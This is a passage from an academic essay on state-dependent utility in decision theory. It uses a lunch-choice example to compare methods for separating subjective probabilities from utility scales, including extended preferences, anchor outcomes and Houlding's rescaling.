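This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which gives a person exactly one set of probabilities only if we have already decided to use the same utility function in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, stresses that P3 and P4 cannot justify that decision. They are conditions on preferences, and the preferences are the same under both descriptions. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls the use of a single utility function a "convention" that the axioms do not imply. Giving up P3 and P4 does not make the probabilities unique either. When Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness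 of Subjective Probabilities*, allowed preferences to vary with the event, they still obtained an expected utility formula, but more than one set of probabilities fit it. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that there are infinitely many further descriptions if utility may also depend on which act the person chooses.

The resulting errors can be large. Tsakas imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She thinks his chance of recovery is 10%. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and the most she will pay for this policy is $10,000. At that price, she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, which makes its probability 90%. But a dollar is worth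 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. With that weighting, her expected loss equals her expected gain when the chance of recovery is 10% (0.1 × 10,000 × 81 = 0.9 × 90,000). Suppose her husband's employer would renew his contract only if his chance of recovery were above 80%. If the employer estimated that chance from her insurance choice, as the observer did, it would renew the contract by mistake.

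### Yen, dollars and constant prizes

An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a prize has the same value in every state, so looking for such a prize does not avoid the problem. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990, using currencies as the example.

Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. A trader is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 200. An observer who counts in dollars treats $1 as worth the same at either rate and concludes that the trader thinks the two rates are equally likely.

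A second observer counts in yen. A prize of 100 yen is worth a dollar at a rate of 100 yen to the dollar, but fifty cents at a rate of 200. The trader would therefore rather win 100 yen at the first rate than at the second, and is indifferent between 100 yen at the first and 200 yen at the second. The observer assumes that a yen is worth the same to her at both rates, and so concludes that she thinks the first rate is twice as likely, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

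Both observers describe her choices correctly. If her utility rises in proportion to the money she receives, she satisfies P3 and P4 in both currencies, and the two descriptions predict the same trades. She lives in New York and buys her groceries there, which is a reasonable argument that dollars are the better measure, but we can't learn those facts from her bets. For the woman at lunch, "soup in both states" is constant only in name, because soup is plainly not worth the same to her in both.

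Some theorists have looked for a better kind of constant. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, uses "essentially constant acts", whose consequences may differ between states but have the same utility in every state. He builds these from the best and worst consequences in each state. If the woman has a single probability of soreness and maximizes expected utility, treating her best dishes as equally good in every state, and her worst as equally bad, sets her scale at 1. This is the same equal-range assumption as before, which she may have good reason to reject.

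Recent models require the same choice of assumptions. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) uses the yen-and-dollars example to explain why its model, which ties the utility of losses to the size of the gain on offer, does not allow such rescaling. The paper claims uniqueness only within a restricted class of models, so anyone who doubts that people's utilities have this form can still doubt the result.

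### Ways of responding

The simplest response is to accept the convention. For predicting a person's choices, a chance of 0.5625 with a scale of 1 works as well as a chance of 0.3 with a scale of 3. Some theorists go further and use only the product of probability and utility. The woman could choose her lunch today from the weights 0.7 and 0.9 alone.

The convention even allows her to learn from some kinds of evidence. Suppose she feels a twinge in her gums, and twinges are twice as likely on days when her mouth turns out to be sore. Under both descriptions, the odds of soreness double and the ratio of the weights goes from 9:7 to 18:7. But suppose instead that a dentist tells her the chance of soreness is 0.4, and she adopts this figure. With a scale of 3, soup now beats the bagel by 1.2 to 0.6. With a scale of 1, the bagel beats soup by 0.6 to 0.4. The two descriptions lead to the same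 choices when she updates the probabilities they already contain, but not when she replaces them with an outside figure. Anyone who relies on other people's forecasts therefore needs to know her own actual scale.

Another response is to learn people's beliefs from something other than their choices. The decision theorist Robert Nau argued in 2001, in a passage Baccelli quotes, that true probability makes sense only as a primitive, something we learn from what people tell us and cannot check against their behaviour. Many economists distrust unpaid answers and prefer to pay people for accuracy, for instance with a fee minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that this fails for the wife of the paralysed man. She believes he has a 10% chance of recovery, but because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, she does best by reporting 90%. Since the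 payment gives her a reason to misreport, simply asking her might work better.

A third approach is to observe more kinds of choice. Karni and Schmeidler, in other work, add preferences between hypothetical lotteries over combinations of states and prizes. Drèze uses acts that shift the probabilities of the states. Other proposals use how people's choices from a menu change as they receive information. Tsakas asks for bets on something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but given that outcome, she does not care whether he took the drug or the placebo. Her bets on which he received therefore reveal her beliefs about it, as long as each bet applies only if he recovers or only if he does not.

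Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 0.2 if he recovered and at 0.6 if he did not. Let *r* be her overall probability that he recovers in the trial. Since the chance of a placebo is 0.5, we have 0.2*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 0.25. The chance that he both takes the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. The method still assumes that she does not care which treatment he had once she knows the outcome, and her choices cannot test this. But an observer can choose a proxy that makes this assumption plausible, whereas it was never plausible that she valued money equally whether or not her husband recovered.

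Researchers disagree about how much more an observer needs. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2004), Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that choices can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the person can influence which state occurs. In 2017 Baccelli argued that when the person has no such influence, a complete solution needs preferences that no choice could express. In his 2019 reappraisal, he rejected Drèze and Rustichini's claim, arguing that the assumptions used to prove that such influence is enough also imply that it is not necessary. He also argued that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, contrary to the common view that it affects every theory of belief equally.

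A different theory can help separate probability from importance. Suppose the woman thinks the chance of soreness is between 0.2 and 0.4, and cautiously judges each order by its lowest expected utility in that range. With a scale of 2, the weights for being well and being sore are 0.8 and 0.4 at one end of the range, and 0.6 and 0.8 at the other. The first pair adds up to 1.2 and the second to 1.4, so dividing by a single number cannot turn both pairs into probabilities, and the rescaling that worked for expected utility fails. Her cautious choices provide information about the scale because the least favourable probability for an order depends on which state it serves worse. This does not help if she has a definite probability of 0.3 and maximizes expected utility, because her choices then allow rescaling.

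### When the probabilities are known

These observers know neither the probabilities nor the scales of the woman at lunch, but she already has her probabilities, perhaps from her dentist. Once the probabilities are fixed, changing them can no longer offset a change in the scales, so the weights determine the scales. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) contains a similar result for decisions in which utility can depend on what would have happened under another option. When different decisions face the same uncertainty, preferences between them identify neither the probabilities nor the utilities. If the probabilities are known, the preferences determine the utilities except for amounts that do not depend on the decision. In the lunch example, those amounts are the zero points, which do not affect what she orders.

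A few choices at different known probabilities can therefore narrow down her scale. If she orders soup when the chance of soreness is 0.3, k_sore must be above 2.33. If she orders the bagel when the chance is 0.2, k_sore must be below 4. If she is indifferent at 0.25, k_sore is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

This works only if she believes the stated probabilities. Suppose the dentist says 0.25 but she thinks the chance is 0.4, and she is indifferent between the two dishes. Her scale is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, but anyone who used the dentist's figure would calculate 0.75/0.25, or 3. They would mistake her doubts about that figure for a stronger concern about having the wrong lunch with a sore mouth.

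It also requires her to have settled preferences about what to order when she is unsure. As with Riedener's definition of the scales, she may need the scale to form those preferences. If she has been scaling both functions from 0 to 1 and choosing the option with the higher average, she will be indifferent at a 0.5 chance of soreness, and calculating her scale from this will return the scale of 1 she assumed. To get a scale that reflects what she cares about, she has to judge how much worse a bagel is than soup when she is sore, compared with how much worse soup is than a bagel when she is well.

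## Comparing outcomes across preference states directly

The woman at lunch can make this judgement by comparing lotteries whose prizes are extended outcomes. The four outcomes are "sore with soup", "sore with a bagel", "well with soup" and "well with a bagel". Her conditional utility functions already cover the comparisons within each state, so she only has to add one comparison that involves both states.

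### Fixing the scale with one indifference

Two lotteries each give her an even chance of being sore. In the first, she gets soup if she is well. If she is sore, she has a one-in-three chance of soup and otherwise gets a bagel. In the second, she always gets a bagel.

| Extended outcome | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Sore with soup | 1/6 | 0 |
| Sore with a bagel | 1/3 | 1/2 |
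| Well with soup | 1/2 | 0 |
| Well with a bagel | 0 | 1/2 |

If she is indifferent between the two lotteries, a one-in-three chance of the right lunch when she is sore is worth as much to her as the certainty of the right lunch when she is well. Let the scale for being well be 1 and its zero point 0, and let *c* be the zero point for being sore. The first lottery then has an expected utility of k_sore/6 + *c*/2, and the second has 1/2 + *c*/2. Her indifference makes these equal, so k_sore is 3, and she should order soup at a 0.3 chance of soreness.

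If one of the lotteries made soreness more likely, the zero point would not cancel, and her answer would also depend on how bad it is to be sore at all, which she can also measure. Suppose she is indifferent between "well with soup" for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of "well with a bagel" and a 0.2 chance of "sore with a bagel". Since "well with soup" has a utility of 0 and "well with a bagel" has a utility of 1, "sore with a bagel" must have a utility of −4. Suppose she is also indifferent between "sore with soup" for certain and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of "well with soup" and a 0.25 chance of "sore with a bagel". Then "sore with soup" has a utility of −1. Soup is 3 units better than the bagel when she is sore, so the scale is 3 again. If the two methods had given different scales, no combined utility function could represent all her answers, and she would have to revise at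 least one answer.

Ranking the four extended outcomes would not have been enough to set the scale. "Sore with soup" could have been at −3.9 instead of −1 without changing the ranking, and the scale would then have been 0.1. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish "level" comparisons, such as whether one person is better off than another, from "unit" comparisons, such as whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The choice of lunch depends only on a unit comparison, and the woman can know how much the right dish matters in each state without knowing how much worse it is to be sore.

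### Preferences under hypothetical odds

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, built a theory of choice on judgements of this kind. In their theory, a person has one set of preferences over ordinary acts, where the chances of the states depend on her own beliefs, and another over lotteries on pairs of a prize and a state, where the chances are stated. Their example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. If the chance of rain is 15%, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15% chance of watching there in the rain and an 85% chance of watching there in good weather. Before hearing any forecast, he can compare this lottery with the one for staying at home.

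Both sets of preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a consistency condition connects them. Both sets must rank two options the same way if the options differ only in what they yield in one state, unless the person gives that state no chance of occurring. Her preferences between acts then provide the weights, and her preferences between the stated lotteries provide the scales separately. Dividing each weight by its scale gives the probability of that state. For example, an observer could infer weights of 0.7 and 0.9 from the woman's lunch orders. If her hypothetical preferences showed that the scales were 1 and 3, the division would give her actual probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

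The theorem makes the combined utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. It also makes the probabilities unique, as long as in every state the person prefers some prize to another. If the woman didn't care what she ate when queasy, her preferences between lunches could not show how likely she thought she was to be queasy.

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) use a single hypothetical probability distribution over the states. They require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences she would have under that distribution. They derive probabilities and state-dependent utilities together from this condition and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose we ask the woman to imagine an even chance of soreness, and her preferences then have weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing both weights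 by the imagined probability of 0.5 gives scales of 1 and 3, and we can then recover her actual probabilities as before.

The answer depends on which hypothetical distribution we use. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this distribution is arbitrary, so the 1983 axioms do not guarantee a unique probability, whereas a system based on Karni and Schmeidler's earlier one does. In the lunch example, an observer who took the same hypothetical preferences but attached chances of 0.6 to being well and 0.4 to being sore would calculate a scale of 4.5 and wrongly infer that the woman's actual chance of soreness was about 0.22. She would not make this mistake herself, provided she really was imagining an even chance when she answered.

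A more basic worry is that people may not have such preferences. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone having to choose between watching a game in the stadium in the rain and at home in the sun. They reply that people often make choices that change the odds. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land is choosing between different chances of dying. The woman cannot choose whether to be sore, but people have many preferences they cannot act on, such as a sick person's preference for being healthy. As Baccelli notes, the lotteries also avoid the impossible acts that Savage's reply to Aumann required.

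### Making preferences part of the outcome

On the redescription view, the woman can describe uncertainty about her preferences as ordinary uncertainty about outcomes that include those preferences. She is unsure which of four such extended outcomes she will get, just as someone buying a raffle ticket is unsure which prize she will win.

On this view, she can maximize expected utility as usual, and evidence about her mouth changes the probabilities in the ordinary way. But this requires her to already have preferences over lotteries between the fuller outcomes. If she has only her two conditional utility functions, replacing "soup" with "sore with soup" and "well with soup" does not put those functions on a common scale.

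Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what goes wrong when someone overlooks this. In his example, a person's preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, depend on her age, *t*. One function that represents them is

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Another is

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, the two functions represent the same preferences, because V is just U multiplied by 100/*t*. But for 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, using natural logarithms, U rises from about 3.79 at age 25 to 3.89 at age 50, while V falls from about 15.16 to 7.78. We cannot read the rise in U as a preference for being older, or the fall in V as a preference for being younger, because her age causes her preferences and we have not yet said anything about her preferences regarding age.

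The functions U and V differ only in the scale they assign to each age, so this is the same problem as in the lunch example. Including the preference state in the outcome allows for a preference across states, but the woman still has to form one.

### Does everyone have the same extended preferences?

Greaves and Lederman illustrate comparisons of this kind with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena can compare being herself and eating meat with being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Philosophers call her ranking of such alternatives her extended preferences. Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow held that everyone has the same extended preferences once we describe the alternatives fully enough, so these comparisons have a single answer.

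The claim is about different people, but it also bears on a single person, because we could treat someone before and after a fundamental change of preferences as two individuals, as Greaves and Lederman note. If Harsanyi were right, the woman would compare the four lunches the same way whether she was sore or well, so we wouldn't need to ask which of her judgements to follow.

Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can prefer being Laurence even if she could not have been him. They point out that we already need to make sense of thoughts about who one is. For example, a deluded man called Heimson may believe that he himself is the philosopher David Hume, without believing that Heimson and Hume are the same person. Makena's preference can have the same kind of content. She can have this preference while knowing who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false.

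Harsanyi's argument for agreement starts from the causes of preferences. If two people seem to have different extended preferences, something in their genes or history must explain the difference. We can add this cause to the description of each life, so that they now compare "a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure and the upbringing that produced it" with a quiet life described in the same way. Harsanyi thought the two people's extended preferences would then agree.

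Broome objects that people do not escape the influence of a cause by thinking about it. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values because he values knowledge, even though he knows he would value it less if he were the adviser. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing their upbringings in more detail would not change these preferences, and he calls the idea that it would free him from the influence of his upbringing a "fantasy".

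Broome finds a second argument for agreement in Harsanyi's work. If I took on every one of your characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so that life would be as good for me as it is for you. The same is true of anyone else who took on your characteristics. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank such lives alike. Broome accepts everything except the last step. He doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better, and thinks well-informed people can reasonably give knowledge and wealth different weights.

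The disagreement can also extend to comparisons within one person's life. Greaves and Lederman use Broome's examples of Olga, who values an academic's life, and Neil, who values a banker's. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather lead an academic's life even if she came to hold those values and that life frustrated them. This conflicts with Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which requires her to respect those preferences. Agreement, the counterpart of acceptance for preference states, is easy to accept in the soup example, since nobody thinks a sore mouth gives her bad taste in food. But a person might reasonably reject it for a craving she despises.

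Dropping the principle of acceptance can lead to contradictions. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer, for their own lives, that a plan go ahead. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Olga without the plan than Neil with it, and would rather be Neil without the plan than Olga with it. If we respect each person's own preferences and the preferences everyone shares, then Olga is better off with the plan than without it, Olga without the plan is better off than Neil with it, Neil is better off with the plan than without it, and Neil without the plan is better off than Olga with it. This ranking is circular. The principle rules out such cases, because these preferences require Olga to think that the plan would be bad for her if she were Neil.

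Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are a poor basis for comparing people's well-being. A theorist could save the link between preferences and well-being by saying that rational people's preferences never conflict with the facts about who is better off. But if rational people can still disagree about whether it is better to be Olga or Neil, there can be no fact about which of them is better off. Among millions of people, at least two will disagree about almost any two lives. Requiring everyone's rational preferences to match the facts exactly would remove the disagreement, but Greaves and Lederman argue that it would leave the link without a proper foundation.

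Combining people's different extended preferences is also difficult. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. They recommend rules that let the ranking of two alternatives depend on how people rank other alternatives. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, by contrast, argues that since we can compare people's well-being but cannot do so from preferences alone, our knowledge of well-being must have some other source.

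### When only some comparisons are possible

Some comparisons are possible even without a complete ranking. Someone who is healthy, safe and comfortable is better off than someone dying of a haemorrhagic fever, on any account of well-being. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, builds a model around such cases. The model ranks pairs of a psychological state and a physical state, and leaves some pairs unranked.

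Pivato imposes two conditions on the ranking. First, when the psychological state stays the same, the ranking must follow that state's preferences, which is the agreement assumption again. Second, for any person's situation, there must be some situation that would be clearly better for someone with a different psychology, and some that would be clearly worse.

In one version, everyone's utility function has the same zero point, but the scales may differ by up to a certain factor, which grows with the psychological distance between two people. If that factor is 2, a utility of 10 for one person is definitely lower than 25 for the other, but we cannot compare it with 15. In another version, everyone has the same scale and only the zero points are uncertain. In that case, a woman might not know whether she was better off sore with soup or well with soup, but she could still choose her lunch,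 because the choice depends only on the scales.

The ranking may have gaps because we don't know how some outcomes compare, or because there is no fact about how they compare. Pivato illustrates both possibilities with physics. Our measurements may be too rough to show which of two distant events happened first, even though one of them did. In special relativity, however, some pairs of events have no such order. If the gaps come from ignorance, the woman has an unknown scale that she might learn more about. Otherwise, there is no exact scale for her to discover, and any she adopts is partly a decision.

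People may be best at comparing psychological states close to their own. The woman could therefore compare being well with being sore in steps, using milder degrees of soreness in between. If the right lunch matters 1.5 times as much when her mouth is tender as when she is well, and twice as much when it is sore as when it is tender, her scale for being sore is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

But chains of local comparisons can lead to contradictions. In Pivato's example, four psychological types are arranged in a ring, and each can compare itself only with its two neighbours. Type 0 with a utility of 9 seems worse off than type 1 with 8, who seems worse off than type 2 with 7, who seems worse off than type 3 with 6, who seems worse off than type 0 with 5. This implies that type 0 is better off with 5 than with 9. Pivato proves that this cannot happen if the comparisons are locally consistent and every loop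 of neighbouring types can be shrunk to a single type by small steps. Degrees of soreness lie along a line, so any loop among them can be shrunk in this way, but this may not be true of moods or moral outlooks.

### Which state makes the comparison?

The woman has to compare the states while she is in one of them. When her mouth aches, she may judge that the right lunch matters 5 times as much when she is sore as when she is not. On a good day, when she has half forgotten the pain, she may say 2.5 times. Either scale gives a combined utility function that agrees with her preferences in both states, so the agreement assumption does not determine which scale to use.

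At a 0.3 chance of soreness, the disagreement makes no difference because both scales are above the threshold of 2.33. At 0.2, the threshold is 4, so she would choose soup based on her sore-mouth judgement and a bagel based on the judgement she makes when well. Why should the judgement she makes when well matter when she is sore?

Sometimes one of the judgements is less informed. If she says 2.5 only because she has forgotten how much a bagel hurts, she could write down how bad it was and use her notes next time. Her judgement while in pain could also be mistaken, since pain may make everything else seem trivial. But if her two judgements still differed when she remembered everything accurately, better information could not settle the matter. Broome's academic and adviser are in this position, since they have no false beliefs to correct.

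She could accept only the comparisons that she would make in both states. At lunch, this rule would settle the choice if the chance of soreness were 0.3, but not if it were 0.2. Pivato considers a similar rule for people, under which one person counts as better off than another only if both think so. With three or more people, though, Pivato's rule can produce the same circular comparisons as the ring of neighbours, so the judgements must also meet a consistency condition.

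She can also reasonably rely on the judgement she makes when she orders, because she is the one who has to choose. Baccelli points out that a person who bets on an event that will change her preferences needs no more agreement with her future self than a person who bets expecting her preferences to stay the same. Both act on their present view of how the prize will matter later. This supports her right to choose, but it does not show that her later self would be wrong to object.

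In a 1995 article in *Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman made a broader attack on such comparisons, targeting the theory that a person's well-being consists only in the satisfaction of her preferences. Grilo (2026) summarized the article in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and Hausman thought the summary was accurate. Hausman considers the claim that Ira is better off in one situation than Jill is in another, and asks whose preference could make it true. A bystander's preference cannot settle how well two other people are doing. Someone might also prefer to be Jill because her life is nobler, even if she is worse off. Anyone who prefers to be Ira because she thinks he is better off has already made the comparison, so her preference cannot be its basis.

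Hausman argues that under the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, the only way to compare people is to set the top of everyone's ranking at 1 and the bottom at 0, provided their utilities have upper and lower limits. None of a person's preferences is satisfied at the bottom of their ranking, so one person cannot have less preference satisfaction there than another. He thinks this rule gives unacceptable results and that we should therefore reject the theory. Each ranking covers everything the person can conceive of, so the rule would not necessarily set the woman's scale at 1. If the difference between soup and a bagel took up 3% of her full range when she was sore and 1% when she was well, her scale would be 3.

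In a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She also challenged his demand that an account of well-being allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, arguing that it would count against other plausible accounts of the good as well.

Hausman's question is easier to answer in the lunch example than in the case of Ira and Jill, because the preference is the woman's own and she needs it to guide her choice, not to establish how well two people are doing. She may well set her scale at 3 because she thinks the pain from a bagel is that bad. Her preference then rests on a judgement about pain, which is a problem only for someone who thinks preferences are the sole basis of well-being.

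The host with the olives is closer to Hausman's bystander, because her own feelings about being an olive-hater are little evidence of how much her guest would mind. Someone who is choosing between a burger and a salad, and is unsure whether eating meat is wrong, can ask how bad the burger would be if it were, but she has to answer while she is still undecided. A convinced vegetarian could say that her estimate is far too low, and a convinced meat-eater could see no reason to give the vegetarian's estimate any weight.

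## Tying the scales to shared outcomes or to money

The woman can compare her lunches with something that a sore mouth does not affect, such as a ticket to a concert next month, when her mouth will have healed. She compares each lunch with the ticket, first supposing that she is well and then supposing that she is sore, and uses the ticket to put both sets of answers on one scale. She still has to judge that the ticket is worth the same to her in both states, but that is easier than judging directly how much more a bad lunch matters when she is sore.

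An anchor outcome is one that has the same value in every preference state. Two anchors, one better than the other, determine the scale and zero point of each state's utility function.

### Why two anchors are enough

Call the worse anchor *a* and the better one *b*. Each has a single value in the combined utility function, whatever the preference state, and we can choose the units so that these values are 0 and 1. The formula U(m, o) = k_m u_m(o) + c_m then gives two equations for each state *m*:

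k_m u_m(a) + c_m = 0

k_m u_m(b) + c_m = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives k_m[u_m(b) − u_m(a)] = 1, so

k_m = 1 / [u_m(b) − u_m(a)] and c_m = −u_m(a) / [u_m(b) − u_m(a)].

She prefers *b* to *a* in every state, so every k_m is positive, and no other numbers satisfy both equations. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses the same algebra to rewrite a single utility function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1.

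In the lunch example, let *a* be going without lunch and *b* be going without lunch but winning the ticket. When she is well, she finds soup as good as a 0.2 chance of *b* (and otherwise *a*), and the bagel as good as a 0.3 chance. When she is sore, the chances are 0.4 for soup and 0.1 for the bagel.

| | Well | Sore |
|---|---|---|
| No lunch | 0 | 0 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bagel | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No lunch, but a ticket | 1 | 1 |

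The right lunch is worth 0.1 when she is well and 0.3 when she is sore, so her scale for being sore is 3. At a 0.3 chance of soreness, soup averages 0.26 and the bagel 0.24. The original functions give the same scale. In them, the gap between soup and the bagel is 1 in each state, and the ticket is worth 10 of these gaps when she is well but only three and a third when she is sore. Since the ticket has the same value in both states, the gap must be three times as large when she is sore.

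Going without lunch may not strictly be an anchor, because being hungry with a sore mouth is worse than just being hungry. But if soreness makes *a* and *b* worse by the same amount, only the zero point changes, and her order stays the same.

### When every function has the same best and worst outcome

Computer scientists face the same problem when they write programs that choose on people's behalf. A program may have only a list of utility functions its user might have, with a probability for each. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines programs that calculate a decision's expected utility under each function and then average the results, weighted by the functions' probabilities. The title repeats "expected" because these programs average twice, first over outcomes and then over utility functions.

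Boutilier warns that the resulting decisions, like the woman's lunch order, depend on how each function is written. Houlding (2008) reports in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that Boutilier addresses this with a condition called "extremum equivalence". All the possible utility functions must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and each of these outcomes must have the same utility in every function.

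Suppose a program books holidays for a user who likes a beach holiday best and staying at home least, but it is uncertain how much she likes a city break. There is a 0.7 probability that she finds the city break as good as a 0.3 chance of the beach, with staying at home otherwise, and a 0.3 probability that she finds it as good as a 0.8 chance. The program can treat the city break as a two-stage lottery that first picks one of these utility functions and then gives her the matching chance of the beach. Her overall chance of the beach is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.45. The program can convert every other option into a chance of the beach in the same way and choose the option with the highest chance. But combining the chances like this makes sense only if the beach is better than staying at home by the same amount under both functions.

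The lunch functions do not meet the condition, since the bagel is the better dish when she is well and the worse one when she is sore. Houlding considers the condition unreasonable for many problems for this reason. Someone who has never eaten a banana may not know whether she will like bananas more or less than apples. He also objects that we may want strengths of preference to vary even when we know which outcomes are best and worst. The condition allows this for outcomes in between, like the city break, but it does not let the gap between the best and worst outcomes vary.

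The condition is also stricter than the algebra requires. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses "anchor outcomes" to mean the best and worst outcomes, but any two outcomes will work if one is better than the other and each has the same value in every function. The concert ticket, for example, worked even though it was not the best thing that could happen to her.

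### Placing each state between the best and worst extended outcomes

Houlding's own method does not require the functions to share any anchors. He calls a preference state a "state of mind" and has the person compare extended outcomes, in four steps:

1. Find the best and worst extended outcomes overall, and give them utilities of 1 and 0.
2. For each state, take the best outcome in that state. Find the probability *q* that makes it exactly as good as a lottery with a chance *q* of the best extended outcome and otherwise the worst. Its utility is *q*.
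3. Do the same for the worst outcome in that state.
4. Multiply the state's utility function by a positive number and add a constant, so that its best and worst outcomes get the utilities from steps 2 and 3.

If she is indifferent between all the outcomes in a state, a single lottery is enough for that state.

For lunch, the best extended outcome is "well with a bagel" and the worst is "sore with a bagel". Based on her earlier answers, these have utilities of 1 and −4, while "well with soup" has 0 and "sore with soup" has −1. On Houlding's scale, "well with soup" is therefore 0.8 and "sore with soup" is 0.6. Choosing the right lunch instead of the wrong one adds 0.2 when she is well and 0.6 when she is sore, so the scale is again 3.

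Houlding's example is a patient choosing a treatment. Each result has a score *s* for side effects and a score *t* for speed of recovery, both from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. She may find that only speed matters to her, with a utility of *t*, or that both matter equally, with a utility of 0.5*s* + 0.5*t*. She judges that the best and worst extended outcomes both occur when only speed matters, so that function already runs from 0 to 1. If both matter, she finds the best result as good as a 0.7 chance of the best extended outcome, and the worst as good as a 0.2 chance. The second function must therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7, so we halve it and add 0.2. (The thesis prints a multiplier of 0.4 and a constant of 0.3, but these do not solve its equations.)

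The rescaling can change which treatment she should choose. Suppose one treatment scores 0 for side effects and 0.8 for speed, and another scores 1 and 0.6. If only speed matters, the first is better by 0.2. If both matter, the second is better by 0.4 on the original scale but by only 0.2 after rescaling. Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that both matter and a 0.6 chance that only speed does. On the original scale, the second treatment's expected advantage is 0.16 and the first's is 0.12, so she should choose the second. After rescaling, the second's expected advantage falls to 0.08 while the first's stays at 0.12, so she should choose the first.

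The method needs only two judgements per state, but they are the same kind the woman made when she compared lunches across states. Houlding admits that making them is "far from trivial" and may be impossible with many states. He suggests describing each state in more familiar terms. For example, bananas might be as nice as the person's favourite food in one state and as bad as her least favourite in another. Her favourite and least favourite foods then serve as anchors for the common scale. This works if she likes each of those foods as much in one state as in the other, which seems likely when she is unsure only about how bananas taste.

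### Joining functions where they overlap

When separate utility functions all describe one set of preferences, a familiar way to combine them is to match their values on the outcomes they share. Suppose someone has rated holidays of up to ten days and, on another occasion, holidays of one to three weeks. Her first function gives a week 4 and ten days 5. Her second gives a week 0, ten days 2 and three weeks 6. If we halve the second function and add 4, the two functions agree on both shared holidays, and three weeks gets 7. One shared holiday would not have been enough, because it would have given us one equation for two unknowns, the multiplier and the amount to add.

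Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Patchwork Constructions of Multiattribute Utility Functions*, address a harder version of this task. The options have several attributes, such as the price and size of a flat, and the decision maker has assessed her utilities only in some regions of the domain. Xie and Zhou assume that her preferences have a simple structure, which they call local utility independence, within each region. They use this structure to build a function for the whole domain that matches her assessments and approximates her utilities elsewhere.

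Utility functions that are each correct on their own region do not always combine into one that is correct everywhere. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, study utility functions that add up a separate number for each attribute. They start with one region and add others one at a time, matching each new function to the existing one where they overlap. They prove that this works if the regions are connected in certain ways. In one of their counterexamples, the function on each region is correct, but the joined function gives two options the same value although the person prefers one of them. The options she finds equally good lie in separate parts of the domain, with no chain of equally good options linking the two parts.

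These methods all require a shared option to have the same value for the person, whichever function it appears in. A week's holiday meets this condition because it is the same holiday in both of her ratings. Soup appears in both lunch functions but doesn't meet it, because "sore with soup" and "well with soup" are different extended outcomes. If we used soup and the bagel as anchors, we would need k_sore + c_sore = 0 for soup and c_sore = 1 for the bagel. The scale k_sore would then be −1, which would reverse her preferences when she is sore.

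Other mistakes are harder to notice. In Aumann's example, a husband enjoys everything half as much after his wife's death. Doubling his utility function for that state makes it equal, for every sum of money, to his function for the state in which she is alive, but it also removes the difference that her death makes to him. A successful match therefore cannot show that outcomes are anchors, although a failure to match can show that they are not.

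*Partition Dependent Expected Utility* (Scholz and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) gives a condition for connecting separate utility scales. Its model divides lotteries into groups, or cells, each with its own utility function. Suppose a person is indifferent between a lottery in the first cell and one in the second, and also between the lotteries in a second, better pair. The "parallel classes" axiom requires her to remain indifferent when she mixes the two lotteries in each cell in the same proportions. The two pairs then determine the multiplier and constant that convert one cell's utility scale to the other's. The lotteries in a pair can have entirely different prizes, but the person must already be able to compare them across cells.

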